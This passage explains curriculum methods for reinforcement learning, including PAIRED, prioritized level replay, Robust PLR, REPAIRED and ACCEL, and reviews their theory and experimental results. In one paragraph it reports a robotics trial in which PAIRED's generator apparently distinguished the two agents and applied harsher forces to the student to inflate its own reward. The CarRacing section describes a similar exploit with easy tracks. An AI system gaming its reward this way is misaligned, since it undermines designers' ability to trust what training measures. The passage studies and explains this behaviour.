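If the antagonist is not perfect, reducing the measured difference may not reduce true regret. Dennis and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the student's policy is still a minimax regret policy under two assumptions. The first is that the student, the antagonist and the generator have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The second is that the antagonist and the generator together form a best response to the student, meaning that they could not gain by changing both strategies at once.

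The proof treats the antagonist and the generator as one player that chooses both a level and a policy for playing it. This leaves a two-player game in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The joint player's best response is to choose the level where the student falls furthest short of the best possible performance and to play it optimally, so its reward is the student's largest true regret. By the minimax theorem, each side's equilibrium strategy in such a game is the one with the best worst case, which for the student is the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

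The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the generator and antagonist respond jointly. Suppose that, in the illustrative table, the student and the antagonist both use policy A and the generator always builds the easy level. The measured regret is 1 − 1 = 0. If only the generator changes and builds the hard level, the regret is still 0, because both agents fail there. If only the antagonist changes, switching to policy B, the regret falls to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The student cannot gain by switching to B either. No player can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the student's true regret on the hard level is 0.7. To expose that weakness, the generator would have to build the hard level and the antagonist switch to policy B at the same time.

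For equilibria without this coordination, Dennis and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The student could always match the antagonist by copying it, so at equilibrium the antagonist cannot do better on the level the generator chose. If the antagonist did better on any other level, the generator would have chosen that level instead. The guarantee is weak when the antagonist performs poorly. In the example, it holds because the two agents are identical, but it does not help the student with the hard level.

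Both results describe a point at which training would stop, but neither shows that training reaches it. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that training several agents by gradient steps is not guaranteed to converge and often doesn't. The case for PAIRED therefore depends largely on experiments.

### Mazes nobody designed

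The maze experiments used a 15 × 15 grid with a wall around the edge, which left 169 cells to fill. After placing the student and the goal, the generator had 50 turns to place walls. Placing a wall on an occupied cell had no effect, so the generator could build fewer than 50 walls. The student saw a 5 × 5 patch of cells and the direction it was facing, and its network had a memory.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a minimax adversary, which kept the generator's design but had no antagonist. To see whether a curriculum emerged, they tracked the mazes throughout training, including the length of the shortest path through each maze the student solved. PAIRED's generator began with short paths and few walls and built longer paths as training went on. By the end, students trained with the minimax adversary and with domain randomization solved paths of about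 the same length, while PAIRED's students solved longer ones.

They then tested the students on hand-designed mazes. All the methods did well in an empty room, but the differences grew as the tests became harder. On a winding layout called Labyrinth, PAIRED's students succeeded in 40% of trials, students of the minimax adversary in 10%, and students of domain randomization in none. On a test called Maze, PAIRED's students succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

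These percentages come from five training runs per method, with ten trials for each trained student, so 18% means nine successes in 50 trials. Trials with the same student are not independent, so the figures are less certain than 50 trials would suggest. Dennis and colleagues also chose the settings for these tests partly by performance on a different maze and a different labyrinth. They searched the settings that PAIRED shares with the minimax adversary equally for both methods, so this probably does not explain the gap, but the type of test was not entirely new to them. The ordering of the methods still fits the argument about rewards. The PAIRED generator built corridors that look like parts of a maze from inside the student's small field of view, though its reward does not refer to mazes.

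The experiments provide weaker evidence about POET. Because many parts of POET are specific to the two-legged walker, Dennis and colleagues tested a stand-in with a population of three minimax adversaries and three students, paired at random for each episode. Its students did no better than those trained with domain randomization. Dennis and colleagues call the stand-in their closest approximation of POET, but it had no counterpart to POET's score filter, so nothing removed the unsolvable levels that a minimax adversary tends to build. The result is good evidence that a population alone does not fix the problems with a minimax adversary, but POET itself might have done better.

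### Pushing a robot over

A maze is either solvable or not, but in many tasks the generator can raise the difficulty gradually. The second experiment used the hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, where each level is a sequence of twisting forces on the joints. Dennis and colleagues first trained the agents for 100 iterations without interference. Over the next 300 iterations, they increased the generator's strength from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength, then continued training without further limits.

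Both kinds of generator reduced the robot's reward as they grew stronger. At full strength, the minimax adversary could make hopping impossible, and it drove the reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator was equally strong, but it would have lost its own reward if it had pushed so hard that the antagonist also fell, so the task stayed feasible. When Dennis and colleagues then tested the policies with different robot masses and levels of friction, the minimax policy performed poorly and PAIRED's policy was more robust.

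As a safeguard, the generator in this experiment saw only the number of the current time step, and the student and the antagonist received the same forces. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes a robotics trial of PAIRED that went wrong. The generator in that trial changed a joint's resistance during the episode. It appeared to tell the two agents apart, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the student while making the task easier for the antagonist.

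The researchers did not establish how this happened. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two agents may have come to visit different states, which would let the generator tell them apart. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the generator could recognize. The measured difference no longer estimates regret if the two agents face different conditions. For example, if the generator gave the antagonist an easy task and the student an impossible one, the difference would be large, although the student's true regret on its own task would be zero. This could not happen in the maze experiments, because the generator finished each maze before either agent entered it.

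### When the antagonist is too weak

Comparing two agents excludes unsolvable levels, but it also excludes solvable levels that neither agent has learned to solve. In the illustrative table, a student with policy A has a regret of 0.7 on the hard level. If the antagonist also uses policy A, the measured regret is 0 − 0 = 0, as on the unsolvable level, so the generator gets no reward for the level that the student most needs to practise.

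Gur and colleagues, who used PAIRED to train agents to fill in forms and book flights on generated websites, point out the consequence. If the antagonist stops improving, the student has to become only as good as the antagonist, and the generator can train it no further. Their remedy, Flexible PAIRED, has no fixed antagonist. Whichever agent does better on a website plays that role, and the generator receives

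max(*R*^A, *R*^P) − ½(*R*^A + *R*^P),

where *R*^A and *R*^P are the returns of the two agents. This equals half the absolute difference between them. If the agent that used to lag pulls ahead, the generator still earns reward, and now it builds levels that train the other one.

Dennis and colleagues had already tried this scheme on mazes, along with one that compared the best agent in a larger population with the population's average. Both variants transferred better than minimax training and domain randomization but worse than the original PAIRED. The variants had a stronger antagonist, but its identity kept changing. Dennis and colleagues explain the worse transfer by arguing that a generator cannot coordinate with a changing antagonist, which breaks an assumption of Theorem 2.

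A flexible antagonist does not help on a level that both agents fail equally, because regret is half the difference between their scores, which is zero. Gur and colleagues describe a shopping site where only one of many buttons leads to the account page. Untrained agents press the wrong buttons and receive similar small penalties, so the measured regret is tiny. Gur and colleagues therefore added a second term to the generator's reward, which penalizes complex websites while the agents fail and rewards them once the agents succeed. Jaques and Dennis report that agents trained on the resulting curriculum succeeded 75% of the time on test websites, four times the rate of the strongest competing curriculum. Because the added term adjusts difficulty directly according to the agents' success, part of that improvement may have little to do with regret.

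Other methods accept that they cannot always tell hard levels from impossible ones. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a score that is zero for any level without a recorded success, because determining whether a complex level is solvable is often intractable.

The confusion is most damaging at the start of training, when both agents are weak and the generator builds at random. Dennis and colleagues tried another maze generator, which went through all 169 cells in order and chose whether to put the student, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. With this generator, the average path that students could solve was about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 with the one they kept. They suspect that, before training, this generator produced impossible mazes more often than the other did. In that case the agents could not learn, and because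 the antagonist never succeeded, the generator received no regret to learn from. They recommend designing the generator so that even its random, untrained choices can produce solvable levels.

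## Does choosing among random levels work better than learning to design them?

PAIRED's generator has to learn which levels are worth building, and it gets almost no signal while both agents are weak. Prioritized level replay (PLR) avoids this because its generator samples levels at random and only its curator adapts to the student. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) introduced the method for simulators whose level generation nobody can control. It requires only that each level has an identifier, such as a random seed, that lets the simulator reload it.

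### How the curator picks a level

Before each episode, PLR decides whether to play a new level or replay an old one. In the main experiments of Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, the student had a fixed set of training levels, and the chance of a replay equalled the fraction it had already seen. If it had seen 50 of 200 levels, the next episode would have a one-in-four chance of being a replay. If the supply of levels is unlimited, the designer sets a constant chance, such as one half, and PLR keeps only the highest-scoring levels in a fixed-size buffer.

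When PLR replays a level, the student plays it again with its current policy, whereas experience replay reuses recordings of old episodes.

After every episode, the curator scores the level by how badly the student predicted its own return. Besides choosing actions, the student's network estimates the value *V* of each state, which is the return it can expect from there on. The error at step *t* is

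δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

where *r* is the reward and *s* the state. A positive error means that the step went better than predicted. For each step, PLR adds up this error and the discounted errors of all later steps, and takes the absolute value of the sum so that good and bad surprises don't cancel. The level's score is the average of these values over the episode.

Large prediction errors might mark a useful level because they are largest on levels at the edge of the student's ability. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and there is no discounting, a student that always solves a maze predicts 1 and gets 1, and a student that never solves it predicts 0 and gets 0. If the student solves the maze half the time, its best prediction is 0.5, and every episode comes out 0.5 too high or too low. Jiang and colleagues therefore expected the score to lead the student from easier to harder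 levels without anyone supplying a measure of difficulty. The score differs from regret, because a solvable maze on which the student always fails has high regret but almost no prediction error.

The curator then ranks the levels by score and computes two probabilities for each level *i*:

*P*_score(*i*) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

*P*_staleness(*i*) = (*c* − *C*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (*c* − *C*ⱼ)

Here *c* is the number of episodes so far and *C*ᵢ is the episode in which the student last played level *i*. The temperature β controls how strongly the curator prefers the top ranks. Staleness matters because a score describes the student as it was when it last played the level, so old scores become unreliable. The probability of replaying a level is a mixture of the two:

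*P*(*i*) = (1 − ρ) · *P*_score(*i*) + ρ · *P*_staleness(*i*)

The table works this out for an invented buffer of three levels after 100 episodes, with β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3.

| Level | Score | Rank | Last played in episode | *P*_score | *P*_staleness | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 95 | 0.889 | 0.1 | 0.652 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 85 | 0.088 | 0.3 | 0.152 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 70 | 0.023 | 0.6 | 0.196 |

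Level C has the lowest score, but the curator is more likely to pick it than level B because the student hasn't played it for 30 episodes. Only the order of the scores counts, so the table would be the same if level A had scored 4 instead of 0.4.

The temperature β strongly affects the score probabilities. With β = 1, they would be 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. With β = 0.1, which Jiang and colleagues used for their main results, level A would get 0.999, so the curator nearly always picks the top-ranked level when choosing by score. It picks other levels when the student has learned from that level and its score has dropped, or when the staleness term selects them.

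### Twenty-eight per cent on average

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, including CoinRun. In each game, the student trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then played unseen levels from the same generator. The baseline used the same learning algorithm but picked its training levels uniformly at random. They did ten runs per game.

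PLR's test returns averaged 128.3% of the baseline's, with statistically significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. The gains varied widely between games. In BigFish, the test return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, which accounts for about 12 of the 28 percentage points of average improvement. In Procgen's maze game, the return stayed at 5.5.

UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the images the student sees during training, did about as well as PLR, at 129.8%. The two methods together reached 176.4%, so they seem to address different weaknesses. In Dodgeball, for example, PLR alone raised the return from 1.7 to 1.8, UCB-DrAC alone raised it to 5.1, and the two together raised it to 10.3. On Procgen's harder setting, which allows 200 million steps, PLR improved on uniform sampling by 35%.

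Both parts of the mixture, score and staleness, were necessary. Jiang reports that sampling by either one alone did considerably worse than picking levels at random. The low temperature may explain why score alone did poorly, since a curator that always takes the top-ranked level can keep returning to a few levels while its scores for the rest go out of date.

To test whether a curriculum emerged, Jiang and colleagues used simple grid worlds whose levels they could sort by difficulty, for instance by the number of rooms to cross. The curator had no access to this sorting. They plotted one run per environment, and in each the curator shifted towards harder levels as training went on, although in the most difficult environment it found no useful order for about the first 4,000 updates. In that environment, a student trained with PLR on only 6,000 levels did better on unseen levels than one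 trained on levels drawn uniformly from all four billion or so.

### A generator and a curator in one game

PLR had good results and a plausible explanation based on prediction errors. PAIRED had a theorem about minimax regret but trained slowly. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, also from 2021, brings the two methods into one framework called dual curriculum design, in which the student has two teachers, a generator and a curator. PAIRED has a regret-seeking generator and no curator, PLR has a random generator and a curator, and domain randomization has only a random generator.

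The framework treats training as a game with three players. With probability *p* the student's level comes from the curator, which seeks the student's regret, and otherwise it comes from the random generator. The student maximizes its average return over this mixture. Suppose that every return lies between *B*⁻ and *B*⁺. At a Nash equilibrium, the student's largest regret is then within

2(*B*⁺ − *B*⁻)(1 − *p*)

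of the smallest that any policy could achieve. The random levels make up a share 1 − *p* of training, so they can raise or lower a policy's average by at most (*B*⁺ − *B*⁻)(1 − *p*) compared with the curator's levels alone. They can make a fragile policy look better by that amount and a robust policy look worse by the same amount, hence the factor of 2.

If returns range from 0 to 1 and the curator supplies 95% of training, the student's worst-case regret is within 0.1 of the lowest achievable. If the curator supplies half, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1.

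Random levels can do harm, as an example from the paper's proof shows. The example has *p* = 0.5, returns between 0 and 1, two special levels, and many ordinary levels. Two specialist policies each get a return of 1 on one special level and 0 everywhere else. Two ordinary policies each get slightly more than 0.5 on one special level, 0 on the other, and slightly more than 0.25 on every ordinary level.

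A student that switches at random between the two specialists averages 0.5 on each special level, and its largest regret is 0.5, the lowest possible. A student that switches between the two ordinary policies averages just over 0.25 on each special level, so its largest regret is nearly 0.75. The curator replays only the special levels, because they have the highest regret, but the random generator almost always produces ordinary ones. Over the mixture of replayed and random levels, the specialists average about 0.25 and the ordinary policies slightly more. The student therefore settles on the ordinary policies, even though their largest regret is higher.

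### Training on less data

The bound shrinks to zero when *p* is 1, meaning the student learns only from the curator's levels. But the curator needs a supply of new levels, and it can't score them until the student has played them. The proposed variant, Robust PLR, has the student play each new level once so that the curator can score it, but updates the student's weights only on replays. With a replay rate of one half, the student learns from only about half of its experience.

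The theorem also requires the curator to seek regret. Prediction error is a poor substitute for regret because, in the long run, it can favour policies whose returns vary widely. The researchers replaced it with scores meant to approximate regret. One of these scores compares the best return so far on a level with the student's predicted return.

The same reasoning applies to a learned generator. REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED) combines PAIRED's generator with two curators, one for the student and one for the antagonist. Both agents play new levels without learning from them, which provides the regret signal used to train the generator. The agents themselves train only on levels from their own buffers. Because the generator and the curators are all designed to maximize regret, the student has a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

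As with PAIRED's theorems, there is no proof that training reaches the equilibrium. The results also assume that the curator can choose any level, but in practice it can choose only from levels the generator has already produced, and it must rely on estimated scores.

### Mazes and racing tracks

The researchers compared the methods in two settings, with ten runs each. One was the 15 × 15 maze from the PAIRED experiments, but with up to 25 walls instead of 50. Students trained for 250 million steps and were then tested on eight kinds of maze, some hand-designed.

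The other was CarRacing, in which the student sees the track from above as an image and controls steering, acceleration and braking. A level is a closed track defined by up to 12 points that the generator places. The student earns a total reward of 1,000 spread over a full lap and loses 0.1 per time step. After 5 million steps of training, the students drove on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, which are too intricate for 12 points to define.

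| Method | Source of new levels | The student learns from | Mean success rate, test mazes | Mean return, Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | random | new levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | learned generator | new levels | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | learned generator | replays only | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | random | new levels and replays | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | random | replays only | 0.6 | 534 |

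In both settings, choosing among random levels beat PAIRED's learned generator by a wide margin. In the mazes, both forms of PLR passed PAIRED's published results well before 250 million steps, although PAIRED had trained for 3 billion. Robust PLR solved the test called Maze about 60% of the time, compared with 18% for PAIRED. Its lead was smaller on Labyrinth, which it solved about 50% of the time, compared with 40% for PAIRED and only about 30% for ordinary PLR. The Robust PLR students learned to roughly follow the right-hand wall, a strategy that works in many mazes.

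Training on less data also helped, most clearly on the racing tracks. Robust PLR made half as many gradient updates as PLR, but its mean return was 126 points higher. Both methods scored levels the same way, so the gain came from not training on new levels. Robust PLR is designed to improve worst-case performance, and its worst return in ten attempts was also higher than the other methods' on many of the tracks.

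In the mazes, the evidence for discarding data is weaker. After 250 million steps, the margins of error around 0.5 and 0.6 overlap. The researchers found a significant advantage for Robust PLR when they compared the methods at equal numbers of updates, which gave it 500 million steps, twice as many as PLR.

Comparing methods by step count also ignores differences in computing time. On the same type of processor, 250 million maze steps took about 40 hours with domain randomization, 100 with PLR and 160 with PAIRED. In the time of one PLR run, domain randomization could therefore have trained for about 625 million steps. PAIRED's antagonist adds computation, and some comparisons don't count its steps. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark of these methods on four-legged robots, counts only the student's steps and notes that PAIRED simulates twice as much as the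 other methods.

The results also depended on the choice of 25 walls. With 50, random mazes already contain a good deal of structure. Domain randomization and all the replay methods then solved almost every test maze after about 500 million steps, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. PAIRED had clearly beaten domain randomization in the original PAIRED experiments, but according to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, domain randomization had only 25 walls in that comparison, while PAIRED's generator could place up to 50. The extra walls may explain part of PAIRED's advantage.

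### Tracks that got easier

In CarRacing, PAIRED's students could no longer drive even the original game's simple tracks. The generator had found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the student. The student never caught up, and the tracks became simpler during training.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined this collapse more closely. Track complexity fell sharply after about 2 million steps. After 5 million steps, the student still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily, even though both agents had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

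PAIRED's generator is supposed to move on to harder levels once the student has learned the easy ones. Here the student didn't learn the easy tracks, while the antagonist did very well on them, so the generator kept earning a high reward for producing them.

REPAIRED, which adds a curator to PAIRED's learned generator, clearly improved on PAIRED. It produced more complex tracks, and its students averaged 293, compared with 19 for PAIRED and 341 for domain randomization. In the mazes, REPAIRED only matched domain randomization. The learned generator was therefore not a better source of levels than random sampling in either setting.

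### How much of this was PAIRED's training?

So far, replay has been compared with only one way of training a generator. Mediratta and colleagues asked whether that training method was the problem. They describe the generator's task as unusually hard for reinforcement learning. In the maze, the generator has many cells to choose from and receives a single reward after placing the last object, and what counts as a good maze keeps changing as both agents learn. The generator often settled early on a narrow range of levels. For instance, when the number of walls could vary from 0 to 60, it drifted towards nearly empty mazes.

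As their main remedy, they gave the generator and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied choices. They also tried behavioural cloning, in which the student learns partly by imitating the antagonist. This suits PAIRED because the antagonist has already found a better way to play any level with positive measured regret. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the student.

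With both the entropy bonus and cloning, PAIRED beat Robust PLR on the Formula One tracks by a clear margin. In the 25-wall mazes, the two changes raised PAIRED's mean success rate over 12 test mazes and five runs from 0.24 to 0.59, close to Robust PLR's 0.64. The entropy bonus alone raised it to 0.45, while cloning alone lowered it to 0.18.

A learned generator can therefore compete with random search, at least in these two environments. PAIRED probably did poorly in 2021 partly because the generator's entropy bonus was too small. The earlier maze experiments tested values up to 0.01, whereas Mediratta and colleagues used 0.05 in the mazes with 0 to 60 walls. But the best cloning method differed between tasks. Two-way cloning worked best on the racing tracks, one-way cloning in the 25-wall mazes, and no cloning in the mazes with 0 to 60 walls. PLR also has settings to tune, but it has no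 second agent whose policy must be kept close to the first's.

In another experiment, they replaced PAIRED's learned generator with a buffer of stored levels and random edits, but still scored levels by the gap between the two agents. In the mazes, this hybrid did worse than PAIRED with the entropy bonus. It also did worse than ACCEL, which uses the same kind of buffer and edits but scores levels by the student's prediction errors. PLR may therefore owe part of its lead over PAIRED to a better way of scoring levels, and not only to random search.

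### When random search runs out

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* suggests why random search succeeds. A maze has many free parameters, but regret may depend on only a few features of the layout, such as whether the route to the goal passes a long dead end. Many different mazes then have high regret for the same reason, so random sampling finds some quickly. The curator can also adapt immediately when the student changes, because it only has to pick a different level from its buffer, while PAIRED's generator needs many small updates.

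This explanation is a conjecture, since the researchers did not measure how many features regret depends on, but their observations fit it. The average complexity of the random generator's mazes stayed the same throughout training, while the routes to the goal grew steadily longer in the mazes that the curator replayed. PAIRED's generator reached similar route lengths, but only after many times more updates.

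The same approach fails if useful levels are too rare. At about 250 steps per maze, a run of 250 million steps covers roughly a million mazes, half of them new. A type of maze that makes up one in a thousand random layouts would appear about 500 times, which is plenty for a curator. A type that makes up one in a billion would almost certainly never appear, so the curator would have no chance to replay it. The researchers expected random search to fail this way in more complex simulators with more free parameters.

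Curation therefore helps most when only some random levels are useful for training. With 50 walls, random mazes were good enough that choosing among them hardly mattered. In a very large design space, random sampling may not produce any useful levels to choose from.

Later methods try to improve the levels available for training. CLUTR keeps PAIRED's learned generator but first learns a compact description of levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* explains that this gives the generator an easier space to search. ACCEL keeps PLR's curator and makes new levels by changing ones that have already proved useful. Li and colleagues still used ACCEL as their main baseline in 2026 because of its leading performance.

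## How does ACCEL make levels harder by editing them?

When useful levels are too rare for random sampling to find, searching near the useful levels already in the buffer may help. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does this, called ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels). ACCEL adds a step to Robust PLR, which trains the student only on replayed levels. After the student trains on a level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to a copy and tests the student on the result.

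### Replay, edit, test

1. ACCEL fills part of its buffer with simple levels, such as empty rooms for the maze task or nearly flat ground for the two-legged walker.
2. The curator picks a stored level, using PLR's mixture of score and staleness, and the student trains on it.
3. ACCEL copies that level and edits the copy at random, making five edits in the mazes and three in the walker task.
4. The student plays the edited copy without learning from it, and ACCEL estimates its regret there.
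5. If the estimate is high enough, the copy enters the buffer, where the curator can later choose it for replay and further editing.

The estimate is a score called positive value loss. It uses the same prediction errors as PLR's original score but counts only those where the student did better than it predicted.

Sometimes the student instead plays a new level from the generator, again without learning from it. In the mazes, the chance of a replay was 0.8, so on average, out of every nine levels the student played, four were replays, four were edited copies and one was new. The student learned only from the replays, so ACCEL has the same guarantee at equilibrium as Robust PLR.

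An edit in a maze adds a wall, removes one or moves the goal. If a new wall lands on the goal or the student, ACCEL moves whichever was there to a random cell. An edit to a walker course raises or lowers one of its parameters by a fixed amount. ACCEL doesn't check whether the edited level is solvable, and an edit can make a level easier as well as harder. Difficulty rises through selection. The scores of easy levels fall as the student masters them, and harder copies replace those levels in the buffer.

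### Three rounds of edits to one maze

The mazes below are invented examples, with a smaller grid than the real ones and three edits per round. S is the student's starting cell, G is the goal and # is a wall.

```
Start      Round 1    Round 2    Round 3
.....      .....      ..#.G      ..#.G
.....      ..#..      ..#..      #.#.#
S...G      S.#.G      S.#..      S.#..
.....      ..#..      ..##.      #.##.
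.....      .....      .....      .....
4 moves    8 moves    10 moves   12 moves
```

Suppose the student earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, however long it takes. Its regret on a solvable maze is then its failure rate. After some training in the empty room, the student reaches the goal 95% of the time, so its regret there is 0.05. ACCEL adds three walls to a copy of the room. The student reaches the goal in half of its test episodes there, so the copy has a regret of 0.5 and enters the buffer.

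The curator later replays this maze until the student solves it 95% of the time too. In round 2, ACCEL closes the gap at the top, adds another wall and moves the goal into the corner. In round 3, it adds three more walls, which create a dead end above the start and a detour near the goal. Each new copy enters the buffer if the student fails on it about half the time. ACCEL builds the eight walls of the last maze in three steps, whereas a random generator would have to place them all at once.

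ACCEL would also have discarded many copies. If the three edits to the empty room had put walls in unused corners, for example, the student would have solved the copy as easily as the original.

Parker-Holder and colleagues traced one maze through 63 generations of edits and used it to test versions of the student saved at four points in training. All four versions could solve the maze at generation 27, and the earliest had the most left to learn from it. By generation 63, only the two latest versions earned a high return.

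### Smoothness, and a wall that breaks it

ACCEL assumes that levels a few edits apart have similar regret. If that is true, editing one high-regret level can produce a batch of others. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) still describes this similarity as a key assumption of the method.

It fails in the illustration, where a single edit can have a large effect. In the round 3 maze, the only way to the right-hand side is through the middle cell of the bottom row. Adding a wall there seals off the goal, which reduces regret from 0.5 to 0. Removing the wall in the centre of the grid shortens the route from 12 moves to 6.

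ACCEL can tolerate such cases because it tests each edited copy before storing it. If the score is accurate, a sealed maze takes up some test episodes but is never used for training. The method depends on how often editing a high-regret level produces another high-regret level. If almost every edit sealed the goal or opened a shortcut, editing could be no better than random sampling.

### One student instead of twenty

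ACCEL borrows POET's idea of mutating courses and keeping the useful ones, but trains a single student on all of them. Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge that POET's specialists may learn to cross courses that ACCEL's student cannot.

ACCEL replaces POET's hand-set score bounds with estimated regret, which it can compute the same way for mazes and walkers. The designer still has to choose the size and number of edits, and usually has to decide what counts as a simple starting level. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that this last choice can be difficult, because in a game such as hide-and-seek, a level that is easy for the agent may need a more complex design.

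ACCEL also needs far less computation than POET, though the paper gives two different figures. In the introduction, Parker-Holder and colleagues claim that ACCEL produces levels of comparable complexity with less than 0.05% of POET's environment steps. In the walker results, they put the share at less than 0.5%. A rough count supports the larger figure. In each round, POET trains up to 20 walkers on 512 episodes of up to 2,000 steps each, about 20 million steps in total. ACCEL's 2.07 billion steps equal about 100 such rounds. That is 0.5% of a 20,000-round run, roughly the scale of the original POET experiments, or 0.05% of a run ten times as long. POET's transfer tests add to its total, but probably don't make it ten times larger.

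The claim of comparable complexity refers mainly to the levels that ACCEL produces. To test it, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ten students for 50,000 updates each on a version of the walker task with POET's five course parameters. They did not rerun POET. During training, a growing share of ACCEL's buffer met all three of POET's conditions for an "extremely challenging" course, although ACCEL has no bonus for novelty. But on newly generated extremely challenging courses, ACCEL's students succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% for Robust PLR and 2% for ALP-GMM, an older curriculum method.

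They also recreated the settings of six extremely challenging courses that POET had solved. ACCEL's average success rate on them ranged from 0 to 12%, and nine of the ten students solved at least one course at least once in 100 attempts. These results are not directly comparable with POET's, because each POET walker had solved one fixed arrangement of obstacles, while ACCEL's students faced a new arrangement on every attempt.

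### Larger mazes and rougher ground

The main maze experiment used five training runs per method on 15 × 15 grids. Parker-Holder and colleagues ran ACCEL, Robust PLR and domain randomization themselves for 20,000 updates. They took the results for PAIRED and the minimax adversary from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, where training had lasted about 30,000 updates. In the walker task, which had eight course parameters, they ran every method themselves, with ten runs of 30,000 updates.

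The table gives plain averages over 12 test mazes and six walker courses. It includes a version of ACCEL that starts from the same random levels as Robust PLR instead of simple ones.

| Method | Mean success rate, test mazes | Mean return, walker courses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 0.05 | −6 |
| PAIRED | 0.39 | −3 |
| Domain randomization | 0.62 | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 0.71 | 103 |
| ACCEL from random levels | 0.88 | 141 |
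| ACCEL from simple levels | 0.90 | 203 |

Parker-Holder and colleagues emphasize the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. By that measure, ACCEL solved nearly every maze, while Robust PLR solved fewer than 80%. They estimate an 80.2% probability that ACCEL would do better than Robust PLR on a new maze of the same kind.

The methods were tuned on three of the 12 test mazes, but leaving those out hardly changes the gap. On the other nine, ACCEL averaged 0.91 and Robust PLR 0.72. The results for individual mazes are much less certain. On the one called Maze, for example, ACCEL averaged 0.72 and Robust PLR 0.54, with standard errors of about 0.2.

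The same students were then tested on 51 × 51 mazes, in which an episode could last more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL's students succeeded 53% of the time and Robust PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful students roughly followed the left-hand wall. On 101 × 101 mazes, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8%, compared with 4% for both Robust PLR and domain randomization.

In the walker task, ACCEL's interquartile mean was close to 75% of the maximum, almost three times Robust PLR's. The plain averages in the table, which include easy flat ground, differ by a factor of two. On the standard "hardcore" course, ACCEL averaged 236, about the same as the 239 scored by a student trained only on that course for a billion steps. Neither reached 300, the score that counts as solving the course.

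### Editing or an easy start?

In the mazes, almost all of ACCEL's advantage came from editing. It scored 0.88 when it started from random levels, and starting from empty rooms instead added only 0.02. In the walker task, editing raised the mean return by 38 points, which is within the margins of error, and starting from easy courses added another 62. Easy starting courses probably helped so much because random courses are often too hard to teach a beginner much, and a beginner may learn only to avoid falling over.

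ACCEL also tests the student on more new levels for each replay than Robust PLR does, which could explain its advantage in the mazes. To check, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced each edited copy with an extra random level. After 10,000 updates, the student's mean success rate was 0.58 without editing and 0.79 with it, so the extra levels alone did not explain the advantage. They also trained an editor by reinforcement learning to make high-scoring changes. With this editor, the student reached 0.74, no better than with random edits.

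Editing may help by producing levels that look alike but require different behaviour. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three descendants of one maze in which the student's first view is similar but the open route lies in a different direction. A student that always turned the same way would fail on some of them. Such variants might also separate the goal from other features that a student could be following instead.

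But editing can make the buffer less varied. In a small experiment with lava-filled grids, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a buffer of 4,000 levels that received no new random levels with one of 10,000 that did. In the smaller buffer, descendants of ten starting levels made up a larger share of the highest-scoring levels, and the student trained on it did worse on the test.

### Later tests in mazes

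Later experiments with ten runs per method found that ACCEL had a much smaller advantage over Robust PLR in mazes. In *minimax*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) rewrote the methods to run faster and compared the new code with the original after 30,000 updates. ACCEL scored 0.75 and Robust PLR 0.71 with the original code, and 0.83 and 0.82 with the new code. The longer training may have given Robust PLR time to narrow the gap. All four researchers had also worked on ACCEL.

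In *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024), ACCEL and ordinary PLR both scored 0.72, domain randomization 0.69 and Robust PLR 0.66. Coward and colleagues note that earlier work compared methods by number of updates, which gives ACCEL more environment steps than PLR. Most methods also did about equally well on hand-designed mazes in *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024).

The large maze advantage reported in 2022 therefore looks unreliable. Those later comparisons did not include the walker task, where ACCEL's lead over the other methods was widest.

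Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested editing in a setting that pairs levels with tasks, where only 2.7% of random pairs were solvable. Over five runs, ACCEL and Robust PLR finished with similar success rates on hand-designed problems, but ACCEL learned faster at first and did better when each method was scored on the problems it solved least often. A version of ACCEL that started only from one-room levels with a single object and a one-step task also performed well, so editing alone could build up the necessary complexity.

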